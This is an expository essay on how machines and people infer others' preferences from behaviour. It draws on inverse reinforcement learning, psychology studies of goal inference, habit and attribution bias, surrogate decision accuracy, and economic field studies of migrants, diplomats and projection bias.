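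What the system can learn depends on how she learns. Suppose we know only that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that the average enjoyment she loses by not always choosing the best kind of film shrinks towards zero. The system can then identify her favourite by assuming it is whatever she watched last, and over time this guess does almost as well as her own choices. But the system can't learn anything reliable about the rest of her preferences. If she watches thrillers every night, she may like all films equally or dislike everything except thrillers.

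The system can learn more if she chooses by noisy rationality, using estimates of her own enjoyment that become accurate over time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it can then calculate her values from the share of her viewing that goes to each kind of film. Suppose a thriller is worth one point more to her than a comedy and $\alpha = 1$, but she chooses at random for the first 20 evenings. The system would typically infer a difference of 0.47 points after 40 evenings and 0.94 after 400.

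This error goes away with time because the viewer stops exploring, whereas the woman who forgets lunch is still forgetting it after 400 days. The proof assumes that the system knows $\alpha$ and that the viewer's real tastes don't change. It doesn't cover someone who comes to like thrillers by watching them, which is how Rigoli and Lennon think people acquire many of their preferences.

### How far ahead people look

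The usual methods also assume that people consider the whole future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the planning distance change with the situation. The study used records of 52 people crossing simulated roads on foot and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Its program trains several planners that share one reward function but look different distances ahead, from 2 to 10 steps in the road-crossing task. It then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

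On episodes not used in training, the new method correctly predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 55% for a standard method. On the highway, the figures were 72% and 63%. A version that kept the same mix of planners throughout each episode reached 62% and 68%, so most of the improvement did not come from letting foresight vary from moment to moment. A program that copied people's actions without inferring any preferences did best, with 69% and 79%.

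The new method changed the predictions more than it changed the inferred preferences. The rewards it inferred correlated with the standard method's at about 0.75 in the pedestrian task and 0.86 in the highway task, almost as high as the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. Nobody knows the participants' true rewards, so we can't say which method came closer.

Kim and colleagues looked for outside evidence in questionnaires. More anxious pedestrians showed less variation in planning distance, but the correlation was only −0.30 and was no longer statistically significant after accounting for task performance. As the researchers suggest, time pressure would provide a more direct test. If the program measures foresight, its estimates of planning distance should be shorter for hurried people.

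### When the model leaves out hunger or habit

The simulated people in these studies had fixed preferences, and the faults were in the mapping, so the simulations mainly measure mapping errors. A source error can arise when what someone wants depends on something the observer's model leaves out, such as a late breakfast or a fast day.

Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) discuss this risk in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of research on how people choose routes and daily activities. If a model can adjust its reward function freely, the inferred rewards may absorb the effects of congestion, recording errors or roads that were not open to the traveller. A driver who avoids a closed road will seem to dislike it. The model must also describe the driver's situation fully enough to explain the next choice, including memory and habitual plans. Tran and colleagues therefore warn that a reward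 function that reproduces today's routes may still forecast badly what drivers will do after a new toll or road closure.

The same can happen with a bodily state. Suppose lunch is worth 2 points to the woman when she is hungry and −2 when she is full, and that a late breakfast leaves her full on 80% of working days. With $\alpha = 1$, she eats lunch on 88% of the days when she is hungry and 12% of the days when she is full, or 27% of days overall. A colleague who knows nothing about the breakfasts infers that lunch is worth about −1 to her, mistaking temporary fullness for a lasting dislike of lunch.

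If a new shift ends the late breakfasts, he will still expect her to eat on 27% of days, but she will eat on 88%. He could have avoided the mistake by recording when she had breakfast, without learning anything new about how people turn wants into actions.

Similar trouble can arise when the observer wrongly believes that a person had certain options. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues which found that such errors are sometimes catastrophic for inference. If the canteen had no food that the woman's religion allows, a colleague who doesn't know this may conclude that she was not hungry.

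A model can mistake habit for preference. Suppose a driver started using a longer road during roadworks and still uses it a year later. A model that omits her past choices will infer that she likes the longer road. Adding yesterday's route will improve the model's predictions, but it won't show whether she is acting from habit, because yesterday's route would also predict today's if she had always liked that road. Economists have the same difficulty with shoppers who keep buying one brand. To separate habit from a lasting preference, an observer needs to know which road the driver took before the roadworks, or to find drivers with similar tastes who never had to take the detour.

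## How well people infer each other's preferences

Someone who knows the driver well may remember which road the driver took before the roadworks. People often know this kind of thing about those they observe, and they can also ask questions. Psychologists have studied how well people infer what others want, mostly by showing or describing someone's behaviour to volunteers and asking them what that person wanted or would do next.

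### Inferring goals from routes and effort

People are good at working out where someone is heading. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, suggest that an observer considers how a sensible person would travel to each possible destination, then judges which destination best fits the route so far. Their model applies Bayes' rule to destinations, as the colleague did to illness, fasting and habit. It assumes that people usually take an efficient route but sometimes stray from it.

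The researchers tested this with animations of a figure moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals. They told volunteers that the figures were intelligent aliens, and asked at several points how likely each goal was. In some mazes, a barrier had a gap that gave a shortcut to goal B. When the figure went round the barrier, volunteers rated B as less likely if there was a gap than if there wasn't, even though the figure took the same path. They seem to have reasoned that a figure heading for B would have used the shortcut.

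A version of the model in which the figure sometimes changes its goal had a correlation of 0.97 with the volunteers' ratings, compared with 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. A crude rule that uses only the latest movements did almost as well, at 0.96, because those movements were enough on most trials. The rule failed when the latest movements fitted two goals equally well. In those cases, volunteers rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the figure had passed up the gap earlier, but the rule gave both goals about the same rating.

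These correlations show that the model describes how people reason, but not that people reason correctly. The figures had no goals of their own, so nobody could check the answers. Nobody could check the human judges' answers in Evans and colleagues' study either.

Infants appear to reason in a similar way before they can walk. Liu, Ullman and colleagues tested 80 ten-month-olds in three experiments (*Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, 2017). In the first, 24 infants watched cartoons of a round character jumping barriers to reach a square or a triangle. The character would jump a low barrier but not a medium one for the square, and a medium barrier but not a high one for the triangle.

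The researchers model the value of an action as the reward for reaching the goal minus the effort of getting there. If crossing the three barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 points of effort, the square must be worth between 1 and 2 points to the character and the triangle between 2 and 3, so the character prefers the triangle. The infants could not learn this by counting visits, because the character reached each shape equally often.

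The character then stood between the two shapes on level ground and approached one of them. Infants tend to look longer at events they do not expect. They looked for an average of 28.4 seconds when the character chose the square and 21.8 seconds when it chose the triangle. Results were similar in a second experiment that replaced the barriers with ramps and a third that used gaps in the floor. The infants seemed to respond to effort in general rather than just the height of a jump.

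Both studies fit Armstrong's suggestion that people share an ability to infer wants from behaviour, and that it needs little teaching. However, the figures in the studies had no bodily needs, upbringing or old routines. Observers only had to work out what a figure wanted, so they could not make a source error.

### Whether observers allow for habit

An observer who assumes that people plan efficiently will misjudge the preferences of someone who acts from habit. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) reports seven experiments on whether observers allow for habit, each with 33 to 264 adults recruited online.

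In the first study, 264 people looked at a map and predicted which way a commuter would go home from work. One group saw him take the shortest route twice, and the other saw it eight times. A new shortcut then opened. Only 6% of the first group and 14% of the second expected him to keep to his old route. The researchers then told everyone that he had kept to the old route and asked why. People cited habit or routine in 43% of the explanations after two trips and 57% after eight.

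The volunteers probably underestimated the influence of habit. Gershman and colleagues cite virtual-maze research suggesting that, after repeating a route nine times, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available.

In the next two experiments, participants estimated how likely a commuter called Bob was to ignore the shortcut after 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 or 100 days. When the instructions mentioned that Bob might have formed a habit, the 51 participants gave higher probabilities for longer periods, with an average correlation of 0.57, but their estimates levelled off at around 50%. Among 33 other participants, whose instructions did not mention habit, the correlation was only 0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. People evidently know that repetition builds habits, but they may not think of it when they predict somebody's route.

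They did think of it in the remaining experiments, which concerned a man starting a new job. His colleagues warn him that his office doorknob works if he turns it clockwise but jams if he turns it the other way. The researchers varied which way the knobs in his home turned, and asked volunteers to predict which way he would turn the office knob, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise).

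| What the man is doing | Knobs at home turn clockwise | Knobs at home turn anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| No further details | 83 | 41 |
| Late for a meeting, turns the knob at once | 85 | 33 |
| Early for work, hesitates first | 84 | 64 |

Volunteers leaned slightly towards expecting him to jam the door despite the warning if his knobs at home turned the other way. They expected this more strongly when he was in a hurry, and expected him to get it right when he hesitated. In the last experiment, they thought a mistake was more likely if he was preoccupied with a coming meeting (average score 54) than if he was concentrating (67). Their expectations were broadly right, since laboratory studies have found that distraction makes people rely more on habit, and there is some evidence that time pressure does too.

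Other volunteers read that the man had jammed the door and trapped a co-worker inside for the day. When his knobs at home turned anticlockwise, 32 of 41 people attributed the mistake to habit, 8 called it an accident and 1 thought he wanted to trap the co-worker. When his knobs at home turned clockwise, 27 called it an accident, 5 thought he had done it on purpose and 9 still chose habit, although habit could not explain it.

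Volunteers also blamed him less when he had the contrary habit, giving an average rating of 48 out of 100, compared with 69 when he didn't. The difference was smaller in the three later experiments, between 7 and 10 points. In one of these, 40 people chose an explanation before rating the blame, and those who chose accident blamed him more than those who chose habit. Whether he was in a hurry made no difference, but people blamed him about 10 points less if he was preoccupied.

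So most of the volunteers understood that the man could want the door to open and still jam it. But Gershman and colleagues had told them which way his knobs at home turned, an important fact that his co-workers would have had to find out. The researchers also had no figures for how often a real person in his position would turn the knob the wrong way, so they could not say whether the volunteers expected habit too often or too seldom. They suspected too seldom, partly because people are more likely to notice themselves planning than acting out of habit.

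Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, tested this suspicion by comparing people's explanations with their behaviour. They asked 112 American college students what led them to drink coffee. According to Miller's *Wake up and smell the habit*, the students rated tiredness as about twice as important as habit. For the next week they recorded their coffee drinking and tiredness every two hours, and habit influenced their drinking as strongly as tiredness did.

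This is close to a direct test of the commenter's claim. Tiredness is physiological and a coffee routine comes from individual history, and the students attributed to tiredness some of the coffee drinking that their routines had caused. "Twice as important" does not measure the size of the mistake, because a rating of importance can't be compared directly with a statistical association. Many cups probably had both causes, since someone who always drinks coffee at eight may also be tired at eight.

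Mazar and Wood found the same tendency in an online experiment with 809 adults. Participants recalled a happy, sad or neutral memory and then pressed one of two keys many times. The researchers then asked them to help with extra trials, which they accepted or refused by pressing one of the keys. Those who had practised the "no" key more were more likely to refuse. Practice affected their answers much more than mood did, but they were more likely to explain their answers by mood.

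Participants made this mistake even when paid for accuracy, and also when explaining other people's behaviour. This is a problem for anyone who checks an inference by asking the person concerned, as Armstrong's argument recommends. If a colleague thinks a student drinks coffee because she is tired, and the student agrees, they may both be overlooking her habit of drinking it.

### Mistaking a circumstance for an attitude

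Much older research concerns observers who give too little weight to circumstances. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short exam answer about Cuba under Fidel Castro. Some read that the writer had been free to take either side, and others that the instructor had assigned it. The students then filled in an attitude questionnaire as they thought the writer would. The questionnaire was scored from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). The researchers repeated the experiment with opening speeches for a college debate.

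| Essay or speech | In favour of Castro | Against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam answer, writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam answer, instructor assigned the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |
| Debate speech, writer chose the side | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| Debate speech, team adviser assigned the side | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

If writers simply do as their instructor says, an assigned essay reveals nothing about their own views, and the difference in the last column should be zero. Readers cut the difference by only about half. They had noticed the instructions, since readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech rated the writer's freedom at 2.1 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Having some readers first write an assigned speech themselves did not systematically change the averages.

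Jones and Harris considered two reasons the readers might have been partly justified. A debater who hated the assignment could perhaps have refused it, and a fluent argument might suggest that the writer believed some of it. To weaken the second explanation, they ran a third experiment with recorded speeches for and against racial segregation, in which the speaker received a list of ready-made arguments. Listeners still attributed clearly different attitudes to speakers instructed to argue opposite sides. Jones and Harris concluded that observers do allow for circumstances, but perhaps not as much as they should.

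Individual judgements varied widely around these averages. Some readers of the assigned pro-Castro essay almost ignored its content, while others took it nearly at face value. They may have relied on their own opinions instead. In the debate experiment, readers who had not written a speech themselves tended to attribute their own view of Castro to whoever wrote the speech they read. The correlation was 0.93, but it came from only seven people.

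Psychologists call this tendency *correspondence bias* or the *fundamental attribution error*, and it has replicated well. For *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Innes-Ker and colleagues (2018) repeated 28 psychology experiments with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories, using about half of their 125 samples for each experiment. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that correspondence bias replicated reliably and that the project's results varied surprisingly little between samples. An entry in FORRT's register of replications, *Cultural variation in correspondence bias*, also records that participants judged the essay writer's attitude partly by the essay.

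Culture still seems to affect how people explain behaviour. A 1984 study by Joan Miller asked Americans and Hindu Indians to explain things that people they knew had done. The two groups' explanations differed clearly among adults but much less among the youngest children, which suggests that people learn these habits of explanation as they grow up. This is compatible with the replication results, because people everywhere may read some attitude into an assigned essay but differ in which explanations come to mind first. The psychologists Miyamoto and Kitayama maintain that cultural differences in the bias are systematic, in a reply listed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Registered Replication Report*.

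In 2006, the psychologist Bertram Malle combined 173 studies of whether people explain their own actions by circumstances and other people's by character, and found an average effect close to zero. The effect appeared for negative events and reversed for positive ones. This doesn't contradict the essay experiments, which did not compare explanations of oneself with explanations of others. But it does mean we shouldn't assume that observers always attribute an action to character more than the person who took it would.

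The essay experiments are only indirect evidence for the commenter's argument, because an instructor's order is a circumstance, not a source of preference. If the canteen is closed and the colleague concludes that the woman is not hungry, he makes the same kind of mistake as Jones and Harris's readers. If the canteen is open and she is fasting, but he concludes that her stomach is upset, he is right that the reason lies in her, but he has picked the wrong source of her preference. Someone could always avoid the first mistake and still often make the second.

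Most of this research cannot detect the second mistake because it sorts explanations into only two kinds, internal and external. *The Social Explanatory Styles Questionnaire* describes psychologist Harold Kelley's classic theory that observers choose an internal explanation if the person has acted this way before in similar situations, acts this way in many situations, and acts differently from other people. A woman with a chronic stomach illness and a woman who has skipped lunch for years could both meet all three conditions. Comparing her with other people would be more useful if the colleague chose the comparison group carefully. If all the members of her congregation are missing lunch today and nobody else is, religion is a likely source.

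### How often people predict correctly

The commenter asked Armstrong what accuracy would be acceptable. Studies of couples and of patients' relatives give some idea of how accurate people are, but a percentage means little unless we know how accurate guessing would be.

In *Older but not wiser*, Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010) asked 58 couples to rate 40 dishes, 40 films and 38 kitchen designs on a four-point scale, and to predict their partner's ratings. The 38 younger couples had been together for about two years on average, and the 20 older couples for about 41. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the partner's rating exactly, so random guessing would score 25%. Across all couples, 40.2% of the predictions were correct.

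| | Younger couples | Older couples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 42.2% | 36.5% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Always giving the most popular answer in the partner's age group | 40.6% | 44.1% |
| How many predictions they thought were correct | 61.6% | 62.0% |

A stranger who knew the most popular answer for each item would have done about as well as the younger partners and better than the older ones. This is a demanding comparison because the researchers calculated the popular answers from the participants' own ratings. When younger participants later tried to guess the popular answers, they were right for only 33% of the items.

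Partners relied heavily on their own tastes when predicting each other's. They were correct 57% of the time when they liked an item equally, but only 31% when their ratings differed. The older couples were no more alike than the younger ones but projected their own tastes more often, which may explain some of their lower accuracy. The study cannot show that couples get worse at predicting over time, because it compared different generations and did not follow the same couples for 40 years.

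Perfect accuracy was also unrealistic because the ratings were unstable. When 100 of the participants rated everything again six to eight weeks later, they repeated their own earlier answer only 53% of the time. If 53% is a realistic ceiling and 25% is the floor, the couples' accuracy was a little over halfway between them. The researchers had also chosen unusual dishes and obscure films so that nobody could rely on memory. Partners probably do better with ordinary dinners, and in the study they were more accurate about food (46%) than about kitchen designs (33%).

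Doctors may ask relatives of seriously ill patients what treatment the patient would have wanted. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a systematic review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs, each made up of a patient and a relative or other representative. Patients said whether they would want treatments such as a ventilator in imagined situations, and their representatives separately predicted the answers. According to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, the representatives were right 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no questions.

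A coin is often too easy a standard. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imagined strokes, representatives correctly predicted 96% of patients' answers about whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so someone who said "yes" for every patient would have done slightly better. The researchers corrected for this with a measure called *kappa*:

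$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Since 97.5% of the representatives also answered "yes", the two groups would have agreed 95.1% of the time even if the representatives knew nothing about their own patients. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Across the study's four scenarios, representatives were right 76.5% of the time, but kappa was never higher than 0.18, and in one scenario it was −0.02.

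Results vary widely between studies. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of research on patients who could no longer decide for themselves, found a median agreement of 71%, with individual results ranging from 33% to 100%.

The evidence is mixed on whether relatives infer a patient's preferences more accurately if they have talked with the patient about treatment. The review of 16 studies found no significant improvement. A 1994 study in the dementia review found that relatives who had had these conversations were considerably more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 study of older couples, cites evidence that such conversations mainly reduce the number of relatives who say they don't know what the patient would want. If so, talking may make relatives more confident without making them more accurate.

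Some wrong answers may not be failed predictions. The paper on life-story narratives cites a study in which 78% of representatives said they focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely set aside their own. It suggests some errors come from differences in how much risk each partner would accept.

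We can't tell from any of these accuracy rates how common source errors are. To separate source errors from mapping errors with the earlier accuracy formula, we would need to know how often predictors named the right source, but these studies scored only whether the prediction was correct. For example, a daughter may correctly predict that her mother would refuse a blood transfusion, but think the reason is fear of needles when it is her mother's religion. These studies would score her prediction as correct. If a doctor offered her mother a tablet made from blood products, the daughter might wrongly accept it on her behalf.

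## Field studies that separate the sources

Researchers can measure how much a source matters without asking people to explain their actions. They compare people who differ in one source but are otherwise alike, such as two shoppers in the same supermarket who grew up in different places. If the shoppers buy different things and nothing else explains it, the difference comes from where they grew up.

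### Shoppers who moved to another state

*The Formation of Consumer Brand Preferences* (Bronnenberg and Dubé, 2016) reports that a leading grocery brand's market share differs by an average of 41 percentage points between its strongest and weakest American cities. Differences in taste could explain this gap, but so could the differences in prices, advertising and shelf space. Shoppers who have always lived in one city can't help us separate the two explanations, because the brand they grew up with is also the one most prominent in their local shops.

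People who have moved can help, because a move changes the shops at once and leaves the shopper's past as it was. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2010), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, combined two years of purchases by 38,098 households with a survey of where the shoppers had lived. For each of 238 types of product, they took a household's purchases of the two best-selling brands and worked out what share went to the top one. They then compared a migrant's share, $y$, with the average shares of people who still lived where they were born, in the migrant's old state ($\mu_{old}$) and new state ($\mu_{new}$):

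$$\beta = \frac{y - \mu_{old}}{\mu_{new} - \mu_{old}}$$

If only present prices and availability matter, migrants should shop like their new neighbours and $\beta$ should be 1. If only childhood matters, $\beta$ should be 0.

Soon after a move, $\beta$ is about 0.6, so roughly 60% of the gap closes immediately. Half of the rest takes about 25 years to close, and a small gap remains even after 50 years. For example, suppose the top brand of mustard accounts for 70% of mustard purchases in the old state and 50% in the new one. On average, migrants buy it about 58% of the time when they arrive and 54% of the time 25 years later.

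Bronnenberg and colleagues conclude that brand preferences built up through past experience explain about 40% of the geographic variation in market shares, and present conditions explain the other 60%. Ignoring shoppers' histories would mean wrongly attributing all of the variation to present conditions. A store manager who sees a newcomer to the area pass over the local favourite might also wrongly infer that the newcomer prefers the taste of her old brand, but in blind tests people often can't tell their preferred brand from its rivals.

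The researchers checked whether people who move already had unusual tastes, using 115 shoppers who had moved within the past year. Before moving, these shoppers bought much the same brands as others in their home state ($\beta$ was 0.09, not reliably different from zero), and their purchases shifted at about the time they moved.

Another check used 52 pairs of brands introduced since 1955. Migrants who had moved before either brand in a pair existed chose between the two just as locals did. If people from a state had a lasting taste for a certain kind of product, their origins should have affected these choices too. Bronnenberg and colleagues repeated the test with randomly chosen introduction dates and found that migrants did differ from locals, so the original test was sensitive enough to detect a difference.

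People who moved after the age of 25 also came to shop more like their new neighbours, though more slowly than younger movers, so preferences are not fixed in childhood. Past experience had more influence on purchases of heavily advertised products and products that people consume in company, such as beer and ketchup. This suggests that experience includes seeing advertisements and watching what other people buy, as well as using the product, but the data cannot fully separate these influences. A shopper's loyalty to her old mustard may therefore come from both her individual history and the culture of her home state, because she acquired the habit where most people bought that brand.

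### Migrants who keep an expensive diet

Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, studied regional food preferences in India. Such preferences can leave people short of food, whereas brand loyalty costs most shoppers little. People in Kerala ate 13 times as much rice as wheat, while people in Punjab ate 10 times as much wheat as rice, although the relative price of the two grains was similar in both states.

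Atkin used surveys of 240,040 Indian households from 1983 and 1987–88, which recorded purchases of 169 foods. About 6% of the households included a husband or wife who had moved from another state. He compared these migrant households with non-migrant households in the same village or city block, so both groups shopped in the same places. Migrants paid 0.3% more for the same product, but this difference disappeared once he accounted for each household's food spending.

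The migrants' diets partly resembled those of the states they had left. The table shows how many calories they ate compared with similar neighbours who spent the same amount on food.

| Migrant households | Difference in calories |
|---|---|
| All | −1.6% |
| Home diet gives fewer calories per rupee than the local diet | −3.2% |
| Home diet gives fewer calories, and husband and wife are both migrants | −7.2% |
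| The quarter whose home diet gives the most calories compared with the local diet | +2.1% |

Migrants lost calories where their traditional foods were expensive and gained them where those foods were cheap. Carelessness with money alone wouldn't explain this pattern, because it should have reduced their calories everywhere. In the worst-affected group, adopting the neighbours' preferences would have added about 160 calories per person per day.

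An observer who ignored culture might infer that a poor family buying expensive rice in a wheat-growing village was not very hungry. This would be a dangerous source error. Even among households at least 250 calories per person per day below the official norm, the worst-affected migrants ate about 5% less than comparable neighbours. Atkin also quotes the official inquiry into the Bengal famine of 1943, in which between 1.5 and 4 million people died. The inquiry's members visited grain stores where wheat was spoiling because people used to rice would not take it, so anyone judging hunger by the demand for wheat would have badly underestimated it.

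Migrants might instead have been unfamiliar with local foods or unable to cook them. Atkin points out that women usually do the shopping and cooking in Indian households, so if this explanation were right, the loss should be larger when only the wife has migrated. He found a larger loss when only the husband had migrated, which fits a difference in preferences if husbands have more say over what the family eats. The average loss disappeared among households whose most recent migrant had arrived at least 20 years earlier, but long-settled migrants still lost calories if their home diet was expensive locally.

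It is harder to tell whether the migrants were making a mistake, because their purchases would be the same either way. Atkin notes that if they knew what they were giving up, the lost calories measure how much they valued their own food. If they underestimated the effects on their health, some of the loss may have been a harm they would have wanted to avoid.

### Diplomats who did not have to pay

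Culture is hard to separate from law, because countries where people disapprove of corruption often punish it too. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) studied unpaid parking tickets among United Nations diplomats in New York. The diplomats came from 149 countries but faced the same law, and for several years their immunity let them ignore fines without punishment. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, they left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million.

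Fisman and Miguel measured the norms of each diplomat's home country with an index of corruption drawn mainly from surveys of experts and investors. They found that diplomats from a country with a score like Norway's had about 80% fewer unpaid tickets than those from a country with a score like Nigeria's. Income did not explain the difference. The demands of work did not explain it either, because the pattern was similar for tickets issued late at night and more than five blocks from the UN.

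An observer who considered only the penalties and ignored culture would have expected nearly all diplomats to park illegally. Norwegian and Swedish diplomats had no unpaid tickets, which the observer might have explained by guessing that they had plenty of parking spaces.

In late 2002, the city began taking away the diplomatic plates of vehicles with three or more unpaid tickets, and violations fell by over 98%. Egypt's rate fell from 141 tickets per diplomat per year to about one every three years. But the proportional relationship between corruption at home and parking violations in New York stayed roughly the same. Suppose one mission had 100 unpaid tickets a year and another had 20. After a 98% cut, they would have 2 and 0.4. The first mission would still have five times as many, but someone who saw only the new figures could easily conclude that the diplomats now had the same respect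 for the rules.

Enforcement almost completely changed the diplomats' behaviour, but there was no sign that it changed the norms they had brought from home. Observers can learn more about those norms by watching people when nobody is enforcing the rules.

Norms at home were still a poor predictor of any particular country's tickets. The correlation between the corruption index and tickets per diplomat was only 0.18 before Fisman and Miguel controlled for other factors. Kuwait had the most tickets, 249 per diplomat per year, despite being less corrupt than average, while Colombia and Ecuador were more corrupt than average and had none.

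Diplomats might also have behaved well because they feared punishment at home. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories about diplomats' parking in New York, most of them about the general problem. Diplomats who collected tickets early in their posting did not leave sooner than others. Fisman and Miguel acknowledge that, despite these results, fear of punishment could have restrained some diplomats. If it did, the tickets reflect what people in the home country tolerate rather than what the diplomat values. The same uncertainty arises with the host who lets his guest eat first.

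Diplomats also tended to leave more tickets unpaid the longer they stayed in New York. The proportional increase was fastest among those from less corrupt countries, though they started from a very low level. Diplomats may have learned that nothing happened to people who didn't pay. By then, their parking reflected their personal history as well as the culture of their home country, so the sources had begun to interact.

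### Hunger, cold weather and projection bias

Hunger can change what a person wants within an afternoon, much faster than culture does. These quick changes matter most when people choose something now and receive it later. Bushong (2025), in lecture slides for the course *Behavioral Economics*, explains *projection bias* as the tendency to know which way our tastes will change but to underestimate how much. People who shop for groceries when hungry know they will be less hungry after dinner, but still buy too much.

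Let $u(c, s)$ be the value of an item $c$ to someone in state $s$, such as hungry or full. A simple way to model projection bias is to let the person's forecast lie between the item's value in the future state, $s'$, and its value in the present one:

$$\text{forecast} = (1-\lambda)\,u(c, s') + \lambda\,u(c, s)$$

If $\lambda$ is 0, the forecast is correct, and if $\lambda$ is 1, the person assumes that the present state will last. Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 3 points more than an apple to a woman when she is hungry and 1 point less when she is full. She chooses a snack to eat next Tuesday just after lunch, when she will be full. With $\lambda = 0.4$, she forecasts that the chocolate will be worth 1 point less than the apple if she chooses while full, and $0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times 3 = 0.6$ points more if she chooses while hungry. She will therefore order the apple in the first case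 and the chocolate in the second, although she will be full on Tuesday in both.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested this with real snacks. They asked people to choose between fruit and junk food to be received a week later, at a time of day when they would or would not be hungry. The snack's value should have depended only on how hungry people would be when they got it, but their hunger when choosing also had a significant effect on what they picked.

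A caterer who took such orders at face value would mistake a passing appetite for a lasting preference. Asking the customers might not help, because they make the same mistake about themselves. A hungry woman may sincerely but wrongly predict that she will want chocolate next Tuesday.

Cold weather can have a similar effect on orders for clothes. Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007), in *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, studied catalogue orders for cold-weather items. They estimate that when the temperature on the day of the order was 30°F lower, the probability of a return rose by 3.95%. On freezing days, some people evidently order coats they don't want enough to keep.

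A retailer who looked only at the orders would overestimate how much these customers liked winter coats. The returns reveal the mistake because they are a second decision by the same customer, made after the weather has had time to change. But the effect is small, so most coats that people order on cold days are probably not mistakes of this kind.

Busse, Pope and colleagues (2012), in *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, found weather effects in much larger purchases. Across more than 40 million vehicle sales, the weather at the time strongly affected whether people bought convertibles or four-wheel-drive vehicles. Across four million house sales, a swimming pool added more to the price if the buyer signed the contract in summer. People also traded in convertibles sooner if they had bought them during a warm spell, according to the Association for Psychological Science's article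 *The Seduction of a Sunny Day*. The researchers ruled out the explanation that buyers had already decided on a convertible and were just waiting for a sunny day.

Buchheim and Kolaska, who studied advance bookings for an outdoor cinema, describe two possible explanations other than projection bias. People may expect the present weather to continue, or today's sunshine may draw their attention to the pleasures of a convertible. Each explanation puts the error in a different part of the mapping. For example, a buyer who expects the sunshine to last is wrong about the weather, while one with projection bias is wrong about their own future tastes. The difference matters less to an observer trying to identify the source, because in all three cases a passing condition affected the purchase, and attributing it to a lasting love of open cars would be wrong.

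### Habit and lasting taste

A shopper who buys the same coffee every week may have a lasting preference for it, or buying it once may have made her more likely to buy it again. Economists call the first possibility *heterogeneity*, meaning lasting differences between people, and the second *state dependence*, meaning that a past outcome itself changes the next one. The economist James Heckman analysed this problem in employment, where people who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work later.

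Suppose Anna has always preferred brand A to brand B. Maria has no preference, but she bought A on her first visit because B had sold out, and since then she has usually bought the same brand as last time. In week 5, the shop sells B at half price.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (B at half price) | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | A | A | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| Maria | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B |

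After four weeks, their records are identical, and most observers would say that both women prefer A. The sale distinguishes them because it gives both a reason to buy B that is unrelated to their tastes or habits. Anna goes back to A when the price returns to normal, but Maria now has a new habit. If the makers of B mistake Maria for Anna, they will think they can't win her over, when a single discount could keep her buying B for months.

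Large numbers of shoppers can look alike in the same way. Imagine a town where half the shoppers buy A 90% of the time and the other half buy it 10% of the time, regardless of what they bought before. The chance that a shopper chosen at random buys the same brand two weeks running is

$$0.5 \times (0.9^2 + 0.1^2) + 0.5 \times (0.1^2 + 0.9^2) = 0.82$$

In another town, all the shoppers are the same. They choose by coin toss in the first week and then have an 82% chance of repeating their last purchase. Two weeks of sales records from the two towns would look exactly alike, however many shoppers they covered.

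A third week of purchases would help distinguish the two towns. Among shoppers who bought B and then A, 50% in the first town will buy A next, because we can't tell from one purchase of each brand which group a shopper belongs to. In the second town, 82% will, because only the last purchase matters. The order of past purchases makes no difference if tastes are fixed, but the most recent purchase counts for more if habit affects choices.

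The order of purchases is reliable evidence of habit only if no other influence on the choice lasts across several purchases. A shopper whose daughter comes to stay for a month may buy B four times in a row because the daughter likes it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that researchers usually see only part of what the chooser sees, so a person who follows a fixed rule can appear to choose at random. The same gap can make the daughter's visit look like a habit. A temporary sale gives better evidence because the shop decides when it happens, but only if the timing is unrelated to changes in what shoppers want. Even then, Maria may have kept buying B because she tried it and liked it, which would be learning rather than habit.

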